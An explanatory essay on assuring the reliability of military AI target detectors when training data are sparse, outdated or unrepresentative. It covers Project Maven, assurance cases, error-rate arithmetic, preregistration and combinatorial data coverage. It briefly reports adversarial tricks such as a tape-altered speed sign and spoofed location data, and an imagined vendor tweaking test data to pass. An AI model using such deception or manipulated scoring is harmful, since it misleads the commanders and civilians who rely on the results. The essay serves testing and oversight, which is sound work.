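# Reliability assurance for military AI when training data is incomplete or changing

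## What justified confidence means and why military data fall short

Reliability assurance means determining how far people can rely on a system for a stated task, and justifying the answer. Reliability here is the probability that the system performs the task without a defined failure under stated conditions. Armed forces have tested aircraft and missiles on this basis for decades. Machine learning makes the work harder because the software's behaviour in the field depends on the recorded examples it learned from, and the examples that armed forces hold are often few, old or from the wrong place.

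In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance in the US Air Force, described a test that shows the difficulty. The closest thing to a record of the remarks is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) shared on 13 December. An experimental target-recognition program performed well when its sensor looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It was then given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, and its accuracy was about 25 percent. Simpson was more worried that the program had estimated its own success rate at 90 percent. Simpson said it was "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had fed it the wrong training data.

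The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from Simpson's account how much of the failure the angle caused. The account is a general's spoken summary, with no count of images and no accuracy figure for the first sensor. The 25 percent figure is therefore an illustration and a poor basis for any estimate about another system.

Vision models have improved a great deal since 2021, but they still have this weakness. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls it brittleness, an algorithm's inability to cope with conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Cummings (2026) finds that by far the largest category of self-driving car crashes comes from possible false detections, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist and the vehicle behind hits it. Self-driving cars are struck from behind in about half of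 their crashes, compared with about 30 percent for human drivers. Nobody knows the cause for certain, but possible causes include shadows and low sun, which a test might easily leave out.

### How a model learns, and what its test score covers

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that developers use a training process to derive the model's procedure from a large number of examples, rather than writing it themselves. The process corrects the model when it gets an example wrong. To train a model to detect vehicles in images, people first mark the vehicles in each picture. The training process then compares the model's output with those marks, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

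A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning, so a tester cannot inspect them to find the rule the model uses to recognise a tank. The model may rely on the shape of the hull, or on the sharp shadow the hull casts in desert sun if that shadow predicted the right answer just as well in training.

Developers divide their examples into three sets. They use training data to set the model's parameters. They use validation data, drawn from the same population, to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as the length of training. They use test data to measure the finished model's performance. Because developers usually have access to the test data too, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's rules for operational testing of AI, also provides for an independent test set. Testers withhold this set from the developer,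 and it shares no items with the data used to build the system.

However testers obtain it, a score is an average over a sample, and it applies to new inputs only to the extent that they resemble that sample. A difference between the inputs used in training or testing and those met in use is called distribution shift. With learned models, testers cannot safely reason from one case to its neighbours as they can in much of engineering, where a bridge that has carried thirty tonnes will carry twenty. The Pentagon's guidebook warns that several factors undermine test teams' ability to generalise from particular tests, including the models' sensitivity to small changes in input and the complex way in which their outputs depend on the training data.

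In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a drone-borne detector flags armoured vehicles for human review. Its developers trained it mostly on summer desert imagery, but a command now wants to use it in a northern region where a fifth of sorties will meet snow. Its detection rate, the share of real targets it flags, is *a* on snow-free sorties and *b* on snowy ones. If vehicles appear equally often on both, the overall rate is 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*. A test set without snow can at best reveal *a*, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8*a*, if the detector misses every vehicle in snow, to 0.8*a* + 0.2, if it misses none. More snow-free images cannot narrow this 20-percentage-point range. Even *a* is uncertain, because it depends on performance over northern fields and forest, while the developers' images mostly show desert.

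### Sparse, changing and unrepresentative data

"Not enough data" is the usual complaint, and it runs together several problems with different remedies.

Data are sparse when few or no recordings of the right kind exist. Defense One points out that a company building self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every angle, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are hard to get. No recordings exist of a war that nobody has fought. One specialist quoted by Breaking Defense (2020) wondered whether developers should bias training data "towards the weird stuff", since a war would almost certainly bring things nobody had seen before. The remedies are to collect data deliberately, keep odd recordings that an archivist might discard, and use synthetic data, which a simulation or generative model produces in place of a sensor. Scarcity hurts testing as much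 as development. If a developer has a dozen pictures of a missile launcher and uses most of them for training, few are left for testing, and the margin of error is wide.

Data that were accurate when recorded can also become outdated when the enemy buys new equipment, the season changes, or crews learn to hide. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a hypothetical autonomous scout that reads its location from a nearby phone tower. An adversary feeds it false information, and it marks the wrong street as a safe path for soldiers. Researchers have done something similar with a civilian car. They used a piece of tape to make the 3 on a 35 mph sign look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. Deception is worse than weather because weather does not depend on the detector's weaknesses, while an opponent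 who learns of a weakness will exploit it as often as possible. The past frequency of a condition is therefore a bad guide to its future frequency.

This problem requires monitoring during use, new tests when something has changed, and a stated point at which old results no longer count. Collecting more data before fielding will not solve it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, says that models in use will certainly meet conditions absent from their training data. It concludes that such models need a kind of maintenance in which users' equipment must record the inputs on which a model failed, and developers must retrain the model and then test it under both the old conditions and the new.

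A dataset can also be large and current but fail to represent the setting in which the system will be used. Simpson's test is the military example, because the data came from one sensor and angle and the system was used with another. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) describes a vision model that learned mostly from desert terrain and may struggle in jungle. Unrepresentative data are the easiest of the three problems to overlook, because the test statistics look good. Adding images of the same sort reduces the margin of error, but the result still measures performance in the wrong setting. Data from the place, sensor and angle of use would help. If those data are unavailable, the fielding authority (the official who decides whether a system may be used) can narrow the conditions of use, which are the declared range of places, seasons,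 sensors, targets, adversary behaviour and tasks for which people may rely on the system.

The hypothetical detector has all of these problems at once. Its desert images are plentiful but unrepresentative, and it has few images of armour in snow. Even if its developers gather a good set of northern winter images, those will start to become outdated when the spring thaw arrives or a new pattern of camouflage net appears.

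### Failures that testers can expect but not predict

Even careful work on the data will leave gaps that nobody has noticed. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects from its surroundings are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data for which its developers built and tested it. In war, harsh conditions, rapid change and an enemy who wants the system to fail make this hard to achieve. Performance in use therefore cannot always match performance in testing, and some of the resulting failures will be inevitable and impossible to anticipate. These are "known unknowns" because people know that such failures will come but not what they will be.

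Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list the most common causes as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data and a mismatch between development and deployment data. They add that it may be impossible to hold anyone accountable for a harm that nobody could specifically have foreseen. However, everyone involved knew that all autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may itself count as foresight.

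Two examples in Popular Science show why it matters to soldiers whether testing has found a system's errors. If testers discover that a targeting camera misidentifies trees as civilians, they can warn its users, who will watch for the error. But if an infrared sensor misidentifies a cluster of radiators as people, and no test included radiators, its users have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting.

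When the study appeared, UNIDIR (2021) quoted Holland Michel as saying that autonomous systems are unique among weapons because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This seems too strong, because Simpson's failure was of a foreseeable kind. A change of sensor and viewing angle is among the first risks an engineer would list. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021, notes in a footnote to its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* that ordinary software and human beings also have limits of competence, but that AI differs in how little science there is on why, when and how it fails.

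The narrower claim still holds despite these objections, and it is the useful one. Testers can estimate how often a detector misses vehicles in snow without being able to predict which vehicle it will miss next, but they need a sample of vehicles in snow to do so. If nobody has thought to collect a sample for a given condition, testers cannot estimate the error rate, and safety depends on whatever limits the damage of an error, such as a fallback mode or a person who checks the output against another source.

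### Justified confidence

Justified confidence in a system is confidence that is no stronger than the evidence and argument behind it. It requires a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Engineers call the three together an assurance case. For the invented detector, the claim might be that it finds a stated share of armoured vehicles on snow-covered ground from a stated height. The evidence might be results on winter images that the developer never saw, and the argument would have to explain why those images represent the region where the drone will fly. People tend to leave out the argument. In Simpson's test there was a claim of sorts, the 90 percent, and there may have been good evidence from the first sensor, but there was no reason to think that the evidence applied to the second.

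The term comes from systems engineering, where the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1:2019 defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence adopted the phrase and the standard's principle that greater dependence on a system calls for stronger grounds. Its members judged that AI systems are often brittle at the limits of their competence, that those limits are hard to locate, and that established testing could not provide the needed assurance. They left users to decide on each occasion how much confidence in an AI system is enough.

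The phrase then spread through the American defence establishment. In September 2022, an Army research board held a workshop titled *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (National Academies, 2023), and the Air Force study recommended that the service codify the concept. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made it part of its assurance staff's mission and named commanders, taxpayers and allies among the people owed such confidence (CDAO, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, 2024). A later Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) recommends including assurance case arguments in test strategy.

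The National Academies committee blurs the meaning of justified confidence a little by using the term in two senses. It first ties justified confidence to direct evidence from design and operational tests, which is close to the standard, and then describes it as how well a system can be expected to justify its own decisions. A system that gives fluent reasons for its outputs may still deserve very little confidence, and an opaque detector can deserve a good deal if it has a long record of relevant tests. The committee is more convincing when it insists that confidence comes in degrees and depends on the task, whereas people had treated trust in hardware as a matter of yes or no. It also adopts a definition by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, by which a system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its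 use "in specified contexts". Assurance under this definition is limited to those contexts, so a detector assured for the desert would still need to be assured for the north.

### Who tests, who decides and who relies on the result

Several people need this confidence for different decisions. The developer builds and trains the model and has an interest in its success. The tester, ideally independent of the developer, measures what it does. The fielding authority weighs the tester's findings against the military need. The commander decides whether to use the system on a particular mission, often without having seen the tests. According to the committee, testers set conditions for release to the field, while users care more about how the system performs in operations and what happens when it degrades than about results from curated settings. Officials who approve high-risk systems want to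 know those systems' boundaries, possible failures and the consequences of those failures.

Testing has traditionally come in two kinds. Developmental testing looks for faults during development and checks the system against its specification. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, says the aim of this testing is to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements. Operational testing has representative users try the system on realistic missions, to judge whether it works in military use. For the invented detector, a developmental test might measure the detection rate on a set of winter images. An operational test would fly the drone in snow, with the analysts who will review its flags, and count how many vehicles the detector and analysts find together. The detector could pass the developmental test and fail the operational one if it raised so many false alarms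 that the analysts stopped looking.

The Air Force has run developmental and operational testing of aircraft as separate phases. A system had to pass the first before moving on to the second, and it went back if it failed. The committee holds that this sequence does not work for AI, because developers retrain models repeatedly as conditions change, and each new version has to be retested on questions that earlier tests had settled. That is a good reason to overlap and repeat the phases, but testers should still check separately whether a model meets its specification and whether it is useful to a crew, since a model that meets its specification may still be of no use to them.

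The fielding authority and the testers first have to write down what the system must do and under which conditions, because they can't judge whether data are representative without this. They can then compare the data with that statement, work out what a limited number of trials can show, and estimate performance in conditions the data don't cover, using simulation, synthetic data and live trials to fill the most important gaps. Before the system goes into use, they need a way to detect changes in conditions and a plan for retesting after every retraining or update. Language models and agents require extra work because the buyer often cannot find out what data went into them. The testers use the results to build an assurance case, which someone independent should check. They then use that case to tell the commander what the system is good for and where to stop relying on it.

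## Stating what the system must do, and under which conditions

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions "over a specific dataset", so testers cannot check a developer's claim that a detector is "95 percent accurate" until someone names the dataset. Accuracy also combines two kinds of correct answer, flagging a vehicle that is there and passing over an empty field. Where vehicles are rare, the figure depends mostly on the empty fields. For example, if one image in a hundred shows an armoured vehicle, a program that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate.

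The manual ties the word "reliable" to explicit, well-defined uses and tells testers to define the operational space. A testable claim states the task, the conditions of use, what counts as a failure, the tolerable rate of each kind of error, and the statistical confidence required. It also states the evidence expiry, which is the date, event or change after which the results no longer support the claim. If any of these is missing, a developer can satisfy the claim with a system its users do not want.

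### A claim for the invented detector

Suppose that the command that wants the hypothetical detector for its northern region would use it from October to March. With invented figures throughout, the claim might read:

> The detector flags daylight drone images that show an armoured vehicle, so that an analyst can review them. The claim covers the named northern region from October to March, using the drone's present camera at heights of 500 to 1,500 metres over bare or snow-covered ground. It excludes night, fog, falling snow, decoys, and vehicles that are more than half hidden. The detector flags at least 90 percent of images that show a vehicle (the rest are misses) and at most 5 percent of images that show none (these are false alarms). It meets both limits over bare ground and over snow separately. Testers must establish each rate with 95 percent confidence. The evidence expires on 31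 March, or sooner if anyone changes the model or camera or the enemy adopts new camouflage.

The rates apply to bare ground and snow separately because an overall rate could hide a failure in one of them. If a fifth of the vehicles appear in snow, a detector that finds every vehicle on bare ground but only half of those in snow still has an overall detection rate of 90 percent. The confidence requirement limits the chance that a detector passes because of a lucky sample. A detector whose true detection rate is below 90 percent should pass that part of the test no more than one time in 20. The number of images needed to achieve this is decided in the test design.

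The invented case has a close parallel in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, and staff asked technology companies to retrain them overnight. An article on Nordot, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. The separate figure for snow is useful, but the claim is incomplete without a false-alarm rate.

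The task also needs to be defined carefully, because a correct detection can still be a poor basis for the decision that follows. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. By that account, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends, and a ground commander then called in an attack that killed the friends and took off the labourer's arm. The US military rejected the labourer's claim. A test that counted vehicles would have scored the detection as correct. The invented claim likewise covers only the presence of armour, so the analyst still has to work out whose it is and whether anyone is inside.

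### Bounding the conditions on the road and in war

Developers of self-driving cars call the declared conditions of use the operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a definition that includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road and traffic features. A maker might, for instance, restrict a system to dry motorways in daylight. Testers can't list every situation on such a road, but they can draw scenarios from the declared domain and measure how much of it they have covered. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the method to AI systems in general.

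In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) see promise in adapting it to military command, but caution that weather, road classes and speeds are fairly easy to state in advance, while a contested military setting is hard to describe that way. They are writing about AI agents that choose their own sources and tools. The invented detector is easier to bound because its only input comes from one camera, but it still faces what Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call a cognitive adversary, an opponent whose explicit aim is to disrupt and defeat the other side's actions.

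An enemy who learns that the claim covers only vehicles at least half in view will try to keep its vehicles less than half in view. The enemy behaviour that a military claim covers should therefore be specified, and the supporting evidence should be treated as out of date when new behaviour appears. The claim's exclusions should perhaps be kept secret.

### What a flag means in different sectors

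The probability that a flag is right depends on the two error rates in the claim and on prevalence, the share of images that really show a vehicle. If prevalence in a quiet sector is 1 percent, 100 of 10,000 images show a vehicle. A detector that exactly meets the claim flags 90 of those 100 images. It also flags 5 percent of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms. Of the 585 flags, about 15 percent are right.

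In a busy sector with vehicles in 20 percent of images, the same calculation gives about 82 percent.

| Per 10,000 images (invented figures) | Quiet sector, 1% prevalence | Busy sector, 20% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images with a vehicle | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 1,800 |
| Misses | 10 | 200 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% |

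For prevalence *p*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The Pentagon's manual calls this share precision, and the detection rate recall. Accuracy is nearly the same in both sectors while precision differs more than fivefold, so the "95 percent accurate" detector's flags may be mostly wrong. Precision can mislead too, because it depends on how common vehicles are in the test set. If half the test images show vehicles, this detector's precision is also about 95 percent, and a developer could truthfully quote that figure to the commander of the quiet sector, where vehicles are much rarer and precision is far lower.

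The chance that an unflagged image contains a vehicle also differs, from about 1 in 940 in the quiet sector to about 1 in 39 in the busy one. These figures assume that the error rates are the same in both sectors, which they may not be. A quiet farming district full of tractors could produce many more false alarms than an empty one. The commander will also seldom know the prevalence exactly, since the enemy largely determines it, so testers should calculate precision for a range of plausible values.

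### Letting consequences and time set the rates

A detector of this kind typically scores each image and flags those that score above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more vehicles but raises more false alarms. The acceptable rates are therefore partly a choice, which should depend on how much harm each error does. In the quiet sector the detector raises about 50 false alarms for every vehicle it misses, and in the busy one it raises two. If a miss does less than about 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, false alarms account for most of the harm in the quiet sector, which is a reason to try a higher threshold there.

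The harm from a false alarm depends on whether anyone checks it. An analyst who dismisses one loses a little time, but an unchecked one could lead to an attack on a tractor. Manson reports an argument among US planners for tolerating more error at sea than in a city, because civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone and nearly every ship left would be hostile. This argument relies on the proportion of ships that are hostile as much as on the harm from each error, and it doesn't hold for any fishing boat that did not get the warning.

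Review reduces the harm from false alarms only if analysts have time for it. As Hepworth and colleagues note, a power to intervene is meaningful only when the operator has enough time to understand the information and decide. If the invented detector's analysts need 20 seconds per flag, the 585 flags from the quiet sector take three and a quarter hours. With only one hour, they could check 180 flags, so the command would have to require a false-alarm rate of about 0.9 percent instead of 5. In the busy sector, the correct flags alone would take ten hours, so even eliminating false alarms would not be enough, and the command would need more analysts or fewer images.

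Maven shows how quickly the time for human review can shrink. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States used the programme's targeting software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. CSIS maintains that analysts still validate the AI's labels and that the added speed does not reduce rigour. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's more worried view that the system's capacity rose from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included language models, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. At full capacity, a two-minute check of every target would occupy about seven people around the clock, which is feasible only if someone has planned for it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses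 told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

Maven's effect on targeting accuracy is disputed. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven improved accuracy or reduced harm. Civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, but policy changes contributed, so the rise alone doesn't establish Maven's effect. To measure that effect, testers would need error rates for comparable targets with and without the system.

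### Choosing the measure before seeing the result

Developers can also inflate a claim by choosing how to score a system after they have seen the results. The scoring methods might differ in their threshold, their definition of a miss, or whether they include blurred images. If a detector falls short of its requirement, but each of ten independent methods has a 5 percent chance of passing it by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Real methods overlap, which lowers the figure, but a buyer who sees only the passing score cannot know how many others the developer tried.

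*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) applies the concept of p-hacking to machine learning in counter-drone radar, using two imagined cases and no experiment. In the military case, a buyer demands at least 85 percent accuracy. The manufacturer trains its model only on data from clear skies and dry ground, an employee adjusts the data until the score passes, and the company cites trade secrets when the buyer asks to see the research design. A hailstorm later makes the radar trigger early. The commander responds too soon, has no time to reload and loses the base. In the civilian case, a start-up wins a tender without disclosing that it trained its model only on fixed-wing drones, and the radar misses a rotary-wing drone at a public event.

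The civilian case stretches the term, because the start-up accidentally left something out of its data rather than picking a flattering measure. The military case fits better, though the buyer's requirement was also part of the problem. A radar that never reported a drone would meet it if fewer than 15 percent of the test recordings contained one. Janssens and Middeldorp add that pressure for a high accuracy figure gives manufacturers a reason to tweak it, and that this is very hard to discover afterwards. They propose preregistration, in which the supplier records the research design, and every later update to it, in advance. They hold governments responsible for demanding this, rather than the commander who relies on the radar.

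Preregistration leaves one way of scoring instead of ten, which brings the chance of a lucky pass back to 5 percent. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared methods for training language models, and the winner depended on how they were scored. One method won on validation score at a matched step, while another won by about 67 percent on the highest reward within the full budget. The paper recommends declaring the measure and the budget before the run, choosing a measure that fits the claim, and reporting every measure for every method.

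*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a template by Hofman and colleagues in which researchers fix the question, data, metrics and baselines before anyone touches the test set. The written claim for the invented detector already specifies much of this, but its testers would still have to record the threshold and the rule for blurred images. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their data, settings and exclusion rules in March 2026, then tested six models that companies released later. Military testers could take a similar precaution by fixing the claim before flying the sorties that supply the images.

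None of this would stop an employee from falsifying data, so testers also need an independent test set. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) advises programme offices to keep revising their metrics with testers and operators, because technical scores may not track performance in operations. That is good advice between tests, but revising metrics during a test would allow the choice that preregistration prevents. Testers can reconcile revision with preregistration by dating each version of the metrics and reporting old results under both the old version and the new.

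### Claims about a war nobody has seen

Commanders may object that they cannot specify the conditions of a war that has not happened. Manson makes a similar point, comparing Ukraine's drone war with the trenches of the First World War, since people had planned for neither. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) says experts find conditions harder to write down as systems grow more complex, and suggests deriving them from operating data and updating them. That could help once fighting has begun, but it offers little beforehand.

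The objection would defeat a claim that the detector works in the next war. A narrower claim only has to specify the conditions for which there is evidence and what it excludes. Armed forces already work this way with other equipment. Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* calls for tests that stress a system to at least the limits of a written mission profile, and for some systems beyond them. Richard and colleagues similarly find that the public record on AI agents cannot support broad claims about a whole system, but that narrower claims could be supported if test methods mature, with expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

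Narrowing the claim can make the system less useful. If night, fog and falling snow take up most of a northern winter, the invented claim could be true but nearly useless, and the fielding authority should find that out before buying the detector. Commanders under pressure may also use a system outside the conditions its claim covers, as American staff did with Maven in 2022. The claim can't prevent this, but commanders can learn from it that they are acting without test evidence, provided they can recognise when conditions fall outside it. A drone crew can see fog but may not be able to tell that a tank is a decoy, so excluding decoys from the claim protects nobody unless the analyst checks the detector's flag against another source.

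## Checking the data against the conditions of use

Once the conditions of use are written down, testers can check whether the data represent them. They list the factors that affect performance, count the examples of each combination of factors, check the labels and the origin of the images, look for misleading cues, and record the gaps. The audit has to cover both the training data and the test data, because the system may fail in conditions missing from the training data, and testers would not discover this if the test data lacked those conditions too.

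### Four datasets and who may see them

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, sets rules for training, validation, test and independent test datasets. Nobody may use the training data to evaluate operational performance. Developers and testers share the test data so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The programme manager and the test organisations choose a "trusted agent", who helps testers look after the independent test set and keep it from the developers.

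To be useful, the independent test set needs more than secrecy. The manual requires it to represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those used in defence planning, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It must contain both familiar examples and new ones unlike the training data, and it should grow over time. Testers should report results separately for familiar and new examples, for the same reason that the written claim separates snow from bare ground.

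Testers need access to the training data to audit it. The manual, which does not apply to generative AI, makes programme managers responsible for getting testers the data and its metadata (information about each image, such as where and when it was taken). Test organisations are supposed to help write that access into contracts. A command that bought the invented detector without this right of access could audit only its own test images.

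### Listing the factors

The written claim lists the first conditions to check: ground cover, season, height, camera, and how much of the vehicle is in view. Past failures can add others, and the best-known military record of such failures is Project Maven's. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In Bloomberg's 2024 comparison of Maven with soldiers, which The Kyiv Independent also reports, snow cut Maven's recognition rate for tanks by about half.

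These figures establish only that terrain and snow belong on the list. They don't include image counts or the soldiers' own rate in snow, so it is unclear how much harder snow makes the task for everyone. They are also out of date. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed the algorithms getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with developers to improve them. The figures also cover only target recognition, which according to CSIS is one of many feeds into the Maven Smart System that commands now use. Shabibi's newer finding, from November 2026, is about the accuracy of strikes, not recognition in snow.

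Developers can test which factors matter by leaving some conditions out of training. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, did this with RarePlanes, a set of satellite images of aircraft. Whether training had covered a type of landscape or an hour of day clearly affected both precision and detection rate. Season detectably affected only the detection rate, and the satellite's viewing angle had no detectable effect on either measure.

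Viewing angle should stay on the list for at least some sensors. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in ATRNet-STAR, a set of images from synthetic aperture radar, which maps the ground in any weather. Shaya varied the radar's angle below the horizontal and held the number of training images fixed. Networks trained at one angle scored 83 to 89 percent at that angle. Mean accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Unlike in Simpson's Air Force test, only the angle changed here, so the angle alone caused the drop.

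### Counting the combinations

Counting images for each factor separately can miss a problem that arises only when two conditions occur together. In *Assured Autonomy*, Kuhn gives the example of a car camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. A dataset with many images of white trucks and bright skies could still have none that show both.

Combinatorial coverage is a way to count such cases. Testers divide each factor into a few values, choose a number *t*, and list every valid combination of values for every group of *t* factors. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in a paper with the same title as the RarePlanes slides, define the coverage of a dataset *D* as |*D*ᵗ| / |*U*ᵗ|, the number of combinations that appear in the data divided by the number of all valid combinations.

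Suppose testers of the invented detector use four factors: terrain (fields, forest, town, marsh), season (autumn, bare winter, snowy winter), viewing angle (steep, medium, shallow) and camouflage (net or none). These give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 full combinations. If the data include every combination except those with snow, the count of pairs is as follows.

| Pair of factors (invented example) | Possible pairs | Pairs covered without snow |
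|---|---:|---:|
| Terrain and season | 12 | 8 |
| Terrain and angle | 12 | 12 |
| Terrain and camouflage | 8 | 8 |
| Season and angle | 9 | 6 |
| Season and camouflage | 6 | 4 |
| Angle and camouflage | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 53 | 44 |

The data cover 44 of 53 pairs (83 percent) but only 48 of 72 full combinations (67 percent). Both percentages seem acceptable even though the data contain no snow cases. A list of the missing combinations is therefore more useful than the percentage, and here it would show that all nine missing pairs include snow.

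Full coverage can also mislead, because a single image is enough to count a combination as present. A dozen well-chosen images could cover all 53 pairs, but they would include only 12 of the 72 full combinations and would be far too few to measure an error rate. Testers should report the number of images for each combination. They should also treat the presence of a vehicle as another factor, because otherwise a thousand images of empty snowfields would count as coverage of snow.

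Shaya's radar experiments include a gap of this kind. In one, the training data showed all 40 vehicle types at 15 degrees but only 30 of them at 60 degrees, so it included every type and every angle but not every combination. At 60 degrees, the networks identified the ten missing types 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when no type had training images at that angle. The networks had apparently learned to treat the look of that angle as a sign of the 30 types shown there in training, and they assigned about 90 percent of the missing vehicles' images to one of those types. A user would see fairly good performance at 60 degrees, with 69 percent accuracy on those 30 types, but would usually get a wrong name for the others, with no warning.

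### Aircraft in two halves of California

Coverage can also compare two datasets by measuring the share of combinations in the place of use that are missing from the training data. This share is |*T*ᵗ \ *S*ᵗ| / |*T*ᵗ|, where *S* is the training data and *T* the data from the place of use. For the invented detector, it is 9 of 53 pairs, or 17 percent, if all 53 occur in the northern region. Swapping the datasets can change the result, since *T* may contain many combinations that *S* lacks even when few are missing the other way.

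Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, applied the measure to satellite images from California, 21,151 from the south of the state and 10,849 from the north. Models had to decide whether an image contained an aircraft. A model trained on the southern images did worse in the north, but a model trained on the northern images, about half as many, did not do worse in the south.

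The researchers described each image by 12 features (the average and variance of six colour measures, such as redness and saturation) and divided each feature into three bands. Pairing each band with each label ("plane" or "no plane") gives 72 possible pairs. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020), an earlier briefing on the same work, lists the counts. The southern images covered 60 pairs and the northern ones 67. Eight of the 67 northern pairs (12 percent) were missing from the south, while only one of the 60 southern pairs (2 percent) was missing from the north. Every missing pair had the label "plane".

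Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues conclude in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that the measure could have predicted the surprising result. The measure agrees with the result in both directions, but two comparisons between one pair of regions are too few to show that it predicts performance in general. The figures also depend on where the researchers drew the bands. Lanus and colleagues cite further work in which models were more accurate on test images whose combinations had all appeared in training, which makes the idea more credible.

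The 2020 briefing also reports an attempt to close the gap. The southern model was 93 percent accurate in the north, against a target of 98. Adding 146 northern images that contained missing combinations of five features raised accuracy to 96 percent, and a slightly different selection of 157 images raised it to 97. Adding the same numbers of randomly chosen northern images gave 95 percent. Part of this advantage may come from the test, because the selected images moved from the northern test set into training and were probably harder than average. If the original model had misclassified all 146, removing them from the test set would have raised its score by about 1.3 points without any improvement in the model. A fair comparison would score both versions on the same northern images, set aside beforehand.

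### Checking labels and provenance

A count of combinations is only as accurate as the labels. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, lists obtaining usable data among the Pentagon's difficulties. It gives the example of submarine detection, for which people must gather and label many images of various submarines. Training one Maven algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, according to the review of Manson's book.

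The most damaging errors are those that annotators and the model both make. Suppose that 100 vehicles appear in the hypothetical detector's snow images, but the annotators mark only 80 because the other 20 are white with frost. If the detector finds 72 of the marked vehicles and none of the others, its measured detection rate is 90 percent and it passes, but its true rate is 72 percent. A second annotator would probably miss the same vehicles. Testers therefore need some images for which they have another record of where the vehicles were, such as position data from vehicles they parked on a range.

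Provenance, the record of where each image came from, shows whether test images are really new. The manual forbids the independent test set from sharing any instance with the other sets, but two frames taken a second apart by one drone count as different instances even though they are nearly identical. Shaya warns of the same problem with radar images of one vehicle taken from neighbouring directions, and therefore does not make new random splits.

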